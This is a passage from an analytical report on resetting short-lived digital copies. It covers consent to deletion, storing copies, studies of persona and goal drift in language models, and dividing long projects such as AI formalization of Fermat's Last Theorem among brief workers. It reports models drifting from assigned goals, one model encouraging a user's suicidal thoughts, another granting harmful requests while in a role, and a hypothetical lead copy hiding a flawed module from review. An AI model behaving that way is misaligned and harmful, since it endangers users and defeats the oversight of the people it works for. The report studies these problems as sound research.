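Even if copies matter morally, it is unclear how bad a reset is for them. Sandberg pointed out that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always ends someone's experience and identity irreversibly. An emulation restored from a backup loses only its memories since the backup. He called this a partial death and thought it seemed less bad. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), imagines a conscious AI called Shriya who dies in a parachuting accident and is restored from a five-month-old backup. Shriya has lost five months and will have to retake a knitting course. The loss would be much greater if the backup were ten years old, and much closer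 to death if it dated from when Shriya was five. Schwitzgebel suggests that death might then be a matter of degree.

If so, the length of a copy's life affects how bad it is to end it. The railway's 1,000-hour review loses 1,000 hours of someone's memories whether four copies work for 250 hours each or a hundred work for ten. If the harm is proportional to the hours lost, the two designs are equally bad. Schwitzgebel's cases suggest that one long loss may be worse than many short ones with the same total, which favours ten-hour lives. But if every ending is a full death, the design with ten-hour lives causes a hundred deaths and the other causes four.

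A reset also does not undo what the copy has already experienced. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once. On that view, a miserable day is as bad for a copy that will not remember it as for one that will, and a hundred identical miserable days are a hundred times as bad as one.

### Agreeing in advance

The simplest defence of resets is that the copies agreed to them. Shulman thought some people would agree, and took one possible reason from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On Parfit's view, what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, such as direct links of memory and intention, or continuity, which is an overlapping chain of strong connections. Shulman also thought that a soldier willing to die for their country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times, if other copies would take up the soldier's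 projects and commitments. Someone who judges actions purely by their results might accept replacement by any copy that would do more good.

Shulman expected the best candidates to combine such views with a talent for the work, and thought operators could strengthen their willingness after copying them. Even someone who cared only about their own future selves would have a reason to cooperate. If they are about to become two copies and care equally about both, they will want each copy to care about the other as much as about itself.

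In their later work together, Bostrom and Shulman are more cautious. They say that nobody should put an AI capable of informed consent to work without it, but that consent does not reliably protect even an AI as capable as a human adult. Somebody may have engineered the consent, or one unusually compliant individual may copy itself so many times that the copies become an enormous exploited underclass. For example, a railway could interview a thousand engineers and copy the only one who didn't mind being deleted. Every copy's consent would be real, but the railway would have chosen that engineer for being willing to give it.

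It is also doubtful whether consent given before copying binds the copy. Suppose the engineer signs an agreement on Friday, has a scan, and goes home. On Monday the copy starts work with a clear memory of signing. It has as much reason as the engineer to say it agreed. Schwitzgebel thinks the restored Shriya should perhaps keep a promise made after the last backup, even without remembering it, if the gap is only five months. The copy seems more strongly bound by a promise it does remember.

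Schwitzgebel also gives Shriya an opposing argument. If someone had started a duplicate of Shriya from the backup in March, it would have lived its own life and borne no responsibility for what the other Shriya did in July. By the same reasoning, the engineer and the copy are different people from the moment they part. The engineer went home on Friday with nothing at stake, while the copy bears the whole burden of the agreement they both remember making. Sandberg told Live Science that contract law would need updating for cases where one party is copied, and asked whether the contract would then apply to both.

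Even people who are never copied can usually change their minds about a decision this serious. A volunteer in a medical trial can withdraw at any time, whatever they signed. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* includes a proposed list of rights for emulations, the first of which is the right not to be shut down against one's will. Bostrom and Shulman observe that current methods of training AI would be extremely unethical if anyone used them on humans, partly because they involve frequent killing and replacement and don't provide for release if a system comes to want it.

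Resets make it especially hard to withdraw consent. Suppose the railway's copy decides after five weeks that it wants to live. The railway resets it anyway at the end of the sixth week, and the fresh copy, which remembers agreeing on Friday but not changing its mind, consents again. Even if every copy changed its mind in its fifth week, each reset would give the railway one that still agreed. The railway should at least let some test copies live out their full term, ask them whether they still agree, and tell the engineer their answers before the engineer signs.

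The railway could reasonably answer that a copy's wish to stay may itself be a result of drift, perhaps because the copy has grown fond of the programmers. But the railway can protect against drift by taking the copy off the review, without deleting it.

### Storing copies instead

An operator could save a copy's final state before switching it off. A stored copy can't influence the project, however far it has drifted, and someone could start it again later. Bostrom and Shulman recommend this for today's most advanced AI systems, preferably by permanently keeping the full state of every terminated instance, so that people could later revive it and give it a better existence. They think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the AI's running costs on this.

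A budget of 0.1% of a copy's running cost would cover another 15 minutes of running for a copy that has worked 250 hours, but only 36 seconds for one that has worked ten. The saved state of a whole brain presumably takes up about as much space in either case, so the shortest-lived copies are the hardest to store on such a budget.

Bostrom and Shulman's fallback suits short lives much better. An operator can keep just enough information to work out the end state exactly. For a copy, that is the snapshot, everything the copy saw and heard, and the random numbers the software used. All the copies share a snapshot, so the railway only has to store it once, and the record of a ten-hour day is short. But recovering the end state requires running the whole day again, and if the copy suffered that day, a second copy will suffer in the same way.

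Storage also helps with moral learning. The charity could store its vegetarian copy, continue with fresh ones, and restore it if other evidence later suggested that it had been right. A stored copy of the railway's engineer would also let investigators find out what had changed it. Stored copies would need good security because, as Bostrom and Shulman point out, pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping.

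Storage benefits a copy only if someone later restarts it. In a 2013 talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg asked when we should shut down an emulation whose existence is not worth experiencing, and whether we would instead store it indefinitely. These questions are most pressing for early emulations, which flawed scans may leave brain-damaged.

BioEdge quotes Sandberg's argument that if we may not pull the plug on a human patient, we may not do it to an emulation in the same condition. He feared this could leave many emulated patients using up resources with no realistic chance of a cure. Storing them until someone can make a better version would save most of those resources, but he was unsure whether that would be permissible.

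Karnofsky suggests retiring temporary copies at a slow speed, which at least gives each copy a life to look forward to. A copy retired at a thousandth of human speed lives through about nine hours in a calendar year. If the cost of running a copy is proportional to its speed, it also costs a thousandth as much as a copy working at human speed. An operator that retired one copy every day would be paying for the equivalent of one extra human-speed worker after 1,000 days, and ten after 10,000.

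## Does behaviour drift within a run, and does restarting undo it?

Short lives protect against value drift only if a copy left running will drift and a fresh one will behave better. Nobody can yet test this on a brain emulation. Language models are the closest existing thing to learned imitators, and researchers have measured how their behaviour changes over long conversations and tasks.

A language model's network normally stays fixed while people use it. Only the context changes. This is the record of the conversation so far, which the model processes before each reply. Starting a new conversation therefore restores the starting state exactly, as a reset restores a snapshot. It is an open question whether the new conversation goes any better, and for how long.

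What has changed also matters. A model that stops obeying an instruction may have lost track of it, like the railway's engineer who forgot to list minor faults. Or its character may change, making it chattier or more cheerful. A change in what it treats as important would be closest to value drift, but few experiments test for that.

### Simulated people who slip out of character

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues had three small open models play a patient seeking counselling, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a chat partner with a life story. Each simulated person talked to another model for 10, 20, 40 or 60 turns. A larger model then judged whether each line fitted the simulated person's starting description.

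The share of lines that fitted ranged from 51% for Gemma 2 2B as the student to 96% for Mistral 7B as the chat partner. Simulated depressed patients tended to recover completely after a few turns of counselling. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that training models to be helpful often makes them too cheerful to play depressed people well.

The simulated people contradicted their descriptions more often than they contradicted themselves. When Llama 8B played the chat partner, only 62% of its lines fitted the description, but 99% were consistent with its earlier lines. An operator who checked a copy only against its own earlier lines could easily miss that it no longer resembled the person copied.

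These scores measure character. Because they average over whole conversations, they don't show whether a simulated person was wrong from the first line or slipped later. The researchers did not compare restarting a conversation with continuing it. They did train Llama further, rewarding it for lines that fitted the description. This raised its score by 21% to 59%, depending on the role, and the score stayed high in longer conversations. Some of what looks like drift may therefore be poor imitation that better training would fix. The researchers warn that such training may penalise justified changes, since real patients sometimes get better.

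Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, separated early failures from later ones and measured something closer to values. They created 1,200 simulated people from the answers of World Values Survey participants and placed each on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (roughly, a concern for security) to self-expression. The simulated people discussed subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age, in repeated conversations of about 15 turns. Each kept a summary of its past discussions, including whether it meant to revise its values.

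More than half of the simulated people failed to express their assigned values at the start. Only 2–7% drifted over the later conversations, even though the set-up invited them to reconsider. If a learned imitator had the same failure rates, an operator who started 1,000 copies would have over 500 with the wrong values from the start and perhaps 20 to 70 that changed later. Resets could help only with the later changes. Atif and colleagues did not test resets, and they judged values by what the simulated people said in discussion, which may differ from how those people would act.

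### Agents that lose their goal

A model may drift from its instructions quickly. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes the suspected cause, which is that the original instructions carry less weight relative to later text as the conversation grows.

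Long tasks are a better test, because an agent's actions show which goal it is pursuing. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built the simulated hedge fund that Menon and colleagues later used to study inherited drift. In their version, the agent was told to pursue either profit or low emissions, and the pressure favoured the other goal.

The drift score compares each agent with a newly started one that has the same instructions but owns no stocks and faces no pressure. If the new agent puts 80% of its available money into stocks that fit the instructions, and the agent under pressure puts in 60%, the drift score is 0.2. This comparison does not test restarting an agent partway through its job.

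After 30 steps under pressure, four models had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 with a brief instruction to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with a brief instruction to minimise emissions. Nearly all of this drift disappeared when the instructions called the goal the models' only goal and told them to ignore the other one. Much of the drift may therefore have come from uncertainty about what the fund wanted.

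In a harder test, agents with clear instructions still drifted when they had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still kept almost perfectly to its original goal after 64 steps, when its context contained over 90,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process).

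Arike and colleagues then tested whether drift depended on the length of the record or its content. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the agents mostly drifted much less. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies and actions with random strings, drift rose with the number of such examples. This is the evidence that pattern-matching is a cause of drift, though most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

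If learned imitators behave in the same way, counting hours is a crude way to limit drift. An engineer who has approved fifty routine modules in one day may be more likely to approve the next without careful review than one who has spent a month on varied work. A reset would break the habit, but a change of task might also break it and be much less disruptive.

When asked about its goal at the end of a run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated the wrong one, whereas GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. An operator could ask a copy the same question before deciding whether to reset it, provided the copy had no reason to hide the answer.

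Some of the newer models that resisted such pressure still had trouble switching goals. Menon and colleagues ran the temporary-goal test with each model completing both phases itself. Most newer models drifted little after the switch, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had difficulty returning to the original goal. Most models drifted more after a temporary phase of 32 steps than after one of 16.

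Arike and colleagues tested only goals given in instructions, not goals that a model acquires in training, which would be a closer parallel to a person's values. The two kinds of goal can also conflict. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) lists a model's own values, outside pressure and accumulated context as possible causes of drift in coding agents, and cites earlier evidence that agents more readily abandon a goal that conflicts with their values.

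This kind of drift would bring a copy closer to the person copied. Suppose the railway told the engineer's copy to ignore minor faults, and after a week the copy began reporting them because it cared about the passengers. A reset could restore the copy's obedience, but it would not protect the engineer's values.

### A change of character without a change of mind

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models playing 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. In each model, they found a direction of activity that separated its usual helpful character from the other roles. They could then use it to measure how far the model had moved from its usual character at each point in a conversation.

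Researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. Models stayed close to their usual character when helping with coding or writing, but moved far from it when a user discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama 3.3 70B, which eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

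Surprisingly little of this depended on the model's previous position. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The earlier conversation still had an indirect influence because it shaped what the user wrote.

Changing the subject could also move a model back towards its usual behaviour. In one example, Qwen 3 32B had agreed to play an information broker who helped with insider trading, and it consistently granted harmful requests. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful request, for a fake passport, about half the time. The insider trading exchange was still in the conversation, so this partial recovery did not require a reset.

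Lu and colleagues tested a remedy that keeps the model's memory, but they did not test fresh starts. They stopped the model's internal activity from leaving its usual range, which cut harmful replies to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of ability. An operator might eventually do something similar for a learned imitator, if a comparable measure existed for a particular person's character.

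These conversations were short and artificial. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 57 real working sessions that people had recorded with the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI. The longest had 2,484 user turns. At several points in a session, the researchers created a branch, asked the model an unrelated question there, and then discarded the branch. Shulman's plan for testing copies from a snapshot works in much the same way.

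One of the questions was what the model's favourite programming language is. One model replied that it had no preferences when the question followed meaningless filler as long as the session, but chose Python when it followed the real session. Another model scored such replies from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to the usual assistant's manner. In the main comparison, 23 models were given the same recorded session, and 17 of them lost at least 0.3 points. The effect was generally smaller on a wider set of questions that were not all about coding.

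An openly stated liking for Python is hardly a corrupted value, and a person may also answer more casually after working with someone all day. But the long record also had practical effects in ordinary chat without tools, where it made models break simple formatting rules and write much longer answers.

The change often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily afterwards. Records from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the change did not depend on the particular history. Compaction, in which the software shortens an overlong record, did not reliably remove the change, so condensing a copy's experience may not work as well as a reset.

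One short exchange reminding the model how to behave restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested, though control exchanges suggested that the interruption itself may have caused much of this effect. When models continued the same job, those with the real record used their tools more accurately, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the useful information it contained. The reminder could correct the manner while keeping that information, which a reset would have erased.

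### Starting again with the same facts

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, made the most direct comparison between starting fresh and continuing. They gave models each of 600 tasks, such as writing a function or solving an arithmetic problem, both with every requirement at once and with one requirement per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the requirements arrived gradually.

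The models kept most of their ability, with results in good runs only 16% lower, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. A model would often guess at a missing requirement, propose a complete answer too early, and then rely on that answer even after receiving information that showed the guess was wrong.

Restating every requirement at the end of the same conversation recovered part of the loss. Giving the same list to a model in a new conversation worked much better, as these average scores on four of the tasks show:

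| Model | Requirements given gradually | Same conversation, full list restated at the end | New conversation, full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 90.9 |

The model has the same requirements in the last two columns, so the difference of 14 to 18 points comes from the earlier conversation, including the model's own failed attempts. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to put everything they have said into one message and start a new conversation with it.

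This is good evidence that a reset can correct mistakes, but it isn't direct evidence about values. The fresh model also started with an unusual advantage, a complete and accurate list of what the user wanted. The railway's engineer would need equally good handover notes. Some gradual tasks caused no trouble. Two models translated a document as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once, presumably because new sentences did not make the earlier translation wrong.

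Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the loss to misunderstanding between user and model, and report that a method aimed at this problem substantially reduced the loss. If they are right, clearer communication could partly replace a reset.

Newer models still have the problem. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five did worse when requirements arrived gradually. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores fell by between 0.137 (Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B).

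Li and colleagues then tried a partial reset. They kept everything the user had written, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but on tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. The change helped most when models had to issue commands to other software, worsened results on coding tasks, and made DeepSeek V3.2 worse overall.

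Repeating the placeholder to match the length of the original replies made almost no difference, so the benefit did not come from a shorter record. Some replies contained bad guesses, and others useful work. Erasing everything the engineer wrote during the review would similarly remove both a mistaken approval and a correct but half-finished calculation.

Erasing only the harmful parts of a record would be better than a full reset. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which giving the requirements gradually had hurt the result, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final answer, though most replacements changed nothing. The researchers could identify the harmful replies only by trying each replacement and scoring the result. Until someone can predict which parts of a record do harm, a full reset is much simpler, though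 cruder.

Companies have seen related problems in their products. In February 2023, Microsoft capped conversations with its Bing chatbot at five turns after long ones produced strange and hostile replies. It relaxed the cap over the following months. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. These cases involve character and safety training, so they are closer to value drift than arithmetic mistakes are, but neither tested fresh starts under controlled conditions.

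### Why a fresh copy may not stay fresh

If each new copy soon changes as the last one did, how much an operator gains from resets depends on how drift builds up.

*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations. Models moved some distance from their intended behaviour and then stayed about that far from it, and reminders of the goal reduced the distance. The simulated customers were small models, so larger ones may behave differently.

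If the engineer gains one unit of drift every hour and nothing removes it, halving the length of each life roughly halves the average drift. If one tenth of the existing drift also fades every hour, drift levels off at ten units, where the hourly gain equals the loss, and is most of the way there after about 20 hours. A copy could also have all its drift from the start, as a badly made imitator would. The table compares the average drift over a life with that of a copy that runs for all 1,000 hours of the review.

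| Length of each life | Steady growth | Levels off | Present from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 250 hours | 25% | 97% | 100% |
| 10 hours | 1% | 42% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 10% | 100% |

If drift levels off this quickly, replacing the engineer every 250 hours barely reduces it, because each new copy spends most of its life as far from the snapshot as its predecessor was. Replacing the engineer every ten hours would remove more than half of the drift. The language model results look more like the last two columns than the first. Many changes appear within a few turns, and most of the wrong values that Atif and colleagues found were there from the start.

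That favours either very short lives or not relying on resets, at least for changes of this kind. A reminder may work better than a reset for a quick change that soon levels off, since the operator can repeat the reminder without erasing the copy's knowledge. Resets are most valuable against a change that keeps growing, but experiments lasting a few hours are badly suited to finding one.

### From hours to decades

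Evidence about how people change over hours has a similar limit. To show how fatigue affects work, Shulman cited a 2006 study by Barger and colleagues, in which doctors in their first year of hospital training reported more mistakes in months when they worked extended shifts than in months without them. This suggests that rest can restore performance, but the study concerned errors and lapses of attention, which a tired doctor may make while caring about patients as much as ever.

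A person's values may take years to change. The language models in these experiments could not change in the same way, because their weights stayed fixed. After one 9,643-step session used by Ding and colleagues, the model had the same weights as before and a longer record to process. A working brain emulation would change as it learned, and so would a learned imitator that kept training on its own experience.

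The experiments are more informative about a learned imitator with a fixed network, which could learn only by adding to its context and notes. Even for this kind of imitator, they tested accuracy, manner and obedience to instructions much more often than values. None tested whether the person imitated would have endorsed the changes in behaviour.

Running more short tests would not show how likely a copy is to drift over a long run. Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that a copy has less than a 10% chance of drifting during a decade of work, or about 20,000 hours. If the risk were the same in every hour, about 570,000 hours of testing without any drift would be enough. The operator could collect them by running 57,000 copies for ten hours each, but would not have observed any copy beyond its tenth hour. If drift came from slowly growing attached to colleagues, the risk would be close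 to zero in the tested hours and much higher later.

Testing whole decades avoids that assumption. If 29 copies each ran for a subjective decade and none drifted, the operator could have the same 95% confidence. At 100 times human speed, the test would take about five weeks, so brain emulations could eventually supply evidence that is almost impossible to collect from language models or people. Judges would still have to tell drift from learning in copies with ten years of experience that the judges lacked. The result would also apply only to decades like the ones tested, and copies of one person might all respond alike to a situation none of them had met.

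## Can long projects be divided among brief workers?

Using short-lived copies is only worthwhile if workers who each work briefly can still finish long projects. Researchers have tested this on a small scale with human volunteers, and in 2026 teams of AI agents completed two very large mathematical projects by splitting them into pieces.

### Ten minutes each

In autumn 2018, the research organisation Ought ran a programming relay that Buck Shlegeris had proposed after reading Christiano's work on amplification. The first player received a puzzle from Project Euler, a website that sets mathematical programming problems and checks answers automatically, and after ten minutes handed over to someone who had never seen the puzzle. Players shared a document for notes and an editor for code, and the relay ended when someone computed the right answer.

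The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, and the relays averaged 72 minutes.

The organisers concluded very little from this result, although it looks bad for brief workers. Fifteen of the puzzles had fewer than five turns, or at most 40 minutes of work. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either, and nobody timed the same people working without handovers. Most players took only a few turns, whereas Ought found that people needed several attempts to get used to making a small contribution and leaving things in good order. The organisers' main lesson was that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

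The longest relay had 41 players and lasted nearly seven hours. It probably failed because of one wrong line of code, which was still there when the last player finished. Finding the mistake required understanding both the puzzle and the program, and each player's ten minutes was too short for that.

One player later reported that some handovers were ten-page documents listing everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. A few took the whole ten minutes to read. The player made the most progress when the notes named a task that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. For example, one puzzle needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, and ten minutes was enough to write one.

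To write notes like these, an earlier player has to give up part of a turn to decide which tasks the puzzle needs. Ought recommended this, along with writing tests for each part of the code and keeping a list of good next steps. In at least one relay, the players themselves thought of using some turns only to tidy the notes.

Giving the next worker more explanation doesn't always help. *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* describes an experiment in which each person could tell the next only a limited amount about how to use a tool. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, and the researchers suspected that the theory led people to stop experimenting too soon. This is a reason for copies to pass on what they tried and what happened, as well as their conclusions.

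It is unclear how well the relay's results apply to copies that live for a day or more. Shlegeris expected the length of a turn to matter a great deal, guessing that ten-second turns would be hopeless and two-week turns much easier. A copy that works for ten hours has 60 times as long as a relay player. But the railway's review is also a longer job relative to each worker's turn. It would take a hundred ten-hour days, while one person could have finished a relay puzzle in the time of two to nine turns.

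### Questions divided into trees

Ought also tested trees of questions like Christiano's. It held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations. In most sessions, the group answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US university admissions test. Each participant saw one small piece of the problem at a time and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or split it further.

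Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few of those they attempted. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of them with more time. It tentatively concluded that dividing up thought was neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, and that the experiments had probably not yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

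Some of the difficulty came from rushing. Ought became more hopeful about limiting message length, perhaps to 400 characters in and out of each piece, than about limiting time. Short messages would keep a copy's inputs small, which Forethought considers useful for testing, but they would not stop the copy from changing as it thought about one small question for months.

Coordination was also harder than expected. Ought had planned for a person to assign the work, but this proved too difficult, so Ought wrote a program instead. The program spread the work evenly, kept two people from taking the same piece, and made sure subquestions had answers before anyone returned to the question above them.

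### A million easy steps

Some very long jobs are easy to divide. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The player can produce it with a simple rule, alternating between moving the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc.

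In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, each worker could make one move and stop. The handover notes would contain only the rule, the position of the discs, and whether the smallest disc moves next, so they would not get longer as the number of moves grew.

Mistakes are still a problem over so many moves. Suppose each worker makes a wrong move once in a thousand times. The operator could give every move to several workers and follow the majority:

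| Workers per move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,049 | practically zero |
| 3 | about 3.1 | 4% |
| 5 | about 0.01 | 99% |

Five mediocre workers per move can therefore complete a million steps without an error, at five times the cost, if their mistakes are independent.

This doesn't show that brief workers can do every million-step job. The Tower of Hanoi has a known procedure, and each move has exactly one right answer for the voters to agree on. If the railway asked five copies of its engineer which part of the software to examine next, it might get five different, sensible answers. Discoveries in research also often change what people should do much later, but solving the puzzle involves no such discoveries.

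### Fermat's Last Theorem in 30,000 pieces

Formalizing a mathematical proof is a much harder job. It means rewriting the proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected formalizing it to take years.

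Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running the company's AI model Claude formalized the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems.

The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that a group at Columbia University had designed for dividing up this kind of work. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain the method:

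1. An agent takes a hard theorem and writes a proof that relies on several smaller theorems, which nobody may have proved yet.
2. Lean checks that the hard theorem really does follow from the smaller ones.
3. Each smaller theorem becomes a task of its own. Any agent can prove it, split it again, or show that it is false.
4. Once agents have proved all the smaller theorems, the platform marks the hard theorem as proved. Nobody has to go back to it.

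Nobody can edit a theorem's statement after submitting it, so work that relies on it can't break. An agent proving one of the smaller theorems doesn't need to know what the theorem is for, so it can catch up quickly however large the project becomes. This solves the problem of notes that eventually take all day to read.

Christiano's tree lacks the second step. In the railway's tree of 40 engineers, every copy could answer its own question correctly, and the answers could still be dangerous in combination. In a formal proof, Lean also checks the step that combines the answers. If two modules could interact to cause a collision, nobody could prove from facts about each module that collisions are impossible.

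The agents' tasks were larger than single moves in a puzzle. Proofs averaged about 440 lines, and one agent wrote a proof of 7,300 lines. The agents produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem, including failed attempts and checks of each other's work.

That checking was necessary because Lean can't determine in advance whether an unproved statement is true, and an agent could waste days on a false one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, shows that other agents usually examined a statement before any attempt to prove it. On the ninth day, an agent caught a false statement shortly after 10 a.m., and the agents had corrected it and proved that whole branch before 1 p.m.

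On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a bigger one). A second agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Both agents ran on Claude, so workers with the same strengths and weaknesses can still catch each other's mistakes if they check in different ways. That is mildly encouraging for a project staffed by copies of one person, although it is unusually easy to settle who is right in mathematics.

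The agents were much worse at telling each other how long things would take. One agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days, when the project's estimate for a theorem it depended on was months. Another passed on a step marked "weeks", and its successor finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major part of the proof, and the agents completed it that evening. These errors could lead agents to prioritise the wrong work, but they couldn't make the proof wrong.

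### Who kept the plan

Anthropic's timeline doesn't include how long each agent ran before someone restarted it, so we can't tell from it whether this was a success for short lives. The one clue is that on the tenth day, a Sunday, an agent reported that a step had gone quickly because a proof it had written on Friday already contained the hard part. Either the agent had kept some memory of its work for at least two days, or it had found its old proof on the platform.

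According to the timeline, the overall route came from a published version of Wiles's argument, and the platform's graph recorded which theorems depended on which and what remained. Anthropic says the graph reduced the effects of the agents' degrading memory. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, occasionally told the agents which theorem to finish soon. The only mathematics people wrote for the project was a one-line statement of the goal.

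Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a later repeat with 1,000 agents running a newer model, without Prove2Me or human steering. The agents finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long. A lead agent split up the work and assigned it to 999 helpers. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in a database they could all read. Automatic messages reminded the lead agent 19 times how much time was left.

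The whole repeat took 28.7 hours, so no agent in it can have worked for longer than that. But the agents were given a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the first project had already proved, so they didn't have to find the main divisions of the problem themselves.

People did more of the planning in the other large project, a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved the list complete in more than 500 articles totaling some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean.

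Axiom's staff gave the agents an initial blueprint with 108 milestones, which is published in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the work consisted of about 380 small tasks. They can't have been very small, because the finished code averages more than 110,000 lines per task. The agents presumably split most of them many more times.

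In all of these projects, the plan outlasted any single piece of work, and much of it was stored where every worker could consult it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when each treats the others like tools, giving them a well-defined input and getting a well-defined output. They stumble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Short-lived copies with narrow assignments fit the first description well.

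A leader is harder to replace than a helper. If the railway reset its 999 helpers every day but let one copy of the engineer lead the whole review, that copy would have 1,000 hours to grow fond of the programmers. It could then protect them by never assigning anyone to check their worst module. The railway could reset the leader too and keep the plan in a database, but each new leader would have to understand the plan well enough to change it.

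### What the workers already knew

These projects don't answer Yudkowsky's objection that people who must stop after a day could never learn enough calculus to invent anything that needs it. The agents already knew advanced mathematics from training, so they didn't have to learn it during the project. Anthropic quotes one agent recalling, with some uncertainty, what Wiles's paper says about the prime number 5, and then working out the rest. In this report's terms, every agent started from a very good trained snapshot.

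They also had a correct proof to follow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, was impressed. But according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks it shows what formalization can now do and that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Anthropic similarly says that this project checked a known proof, while recent work with AI on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, led to new mathematics.

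Wiles's experience shows what brief workers might find difficult. In 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap in his proof. He spent a year trying to repair it, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he realised that an approach he had discarded would work.

Wiles could do this because he remembered the discarded approach and had learned a great deal since abandoning it. A chain of short-lived copies would need a note about the approach, and a later copy would have to read it at a moment when it could see the new use. Such notes filled the relay's ten-page documents. A searchable record might help. Agents on Prove2Me must describe every theorem and proof in ordinary language, and are told to search for existing theorems before adding new ones. But a proved theorem is easier to search for than a half-formed idea that someone gave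 up on.

Axiom's project went a little further beyond its sources. Most of the problems its agents found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, but 34 were significant. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Axiom's team had to find another route, and the project produced a new result in group theory. According to Huxiu, two experts, Lyons and Solomon, collaborated on the repair, which builds on a theory Solomon developed in 1976. A divided project can therefore produce something new, although in this case people with decades of experience helped.

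### How much depends on the checker

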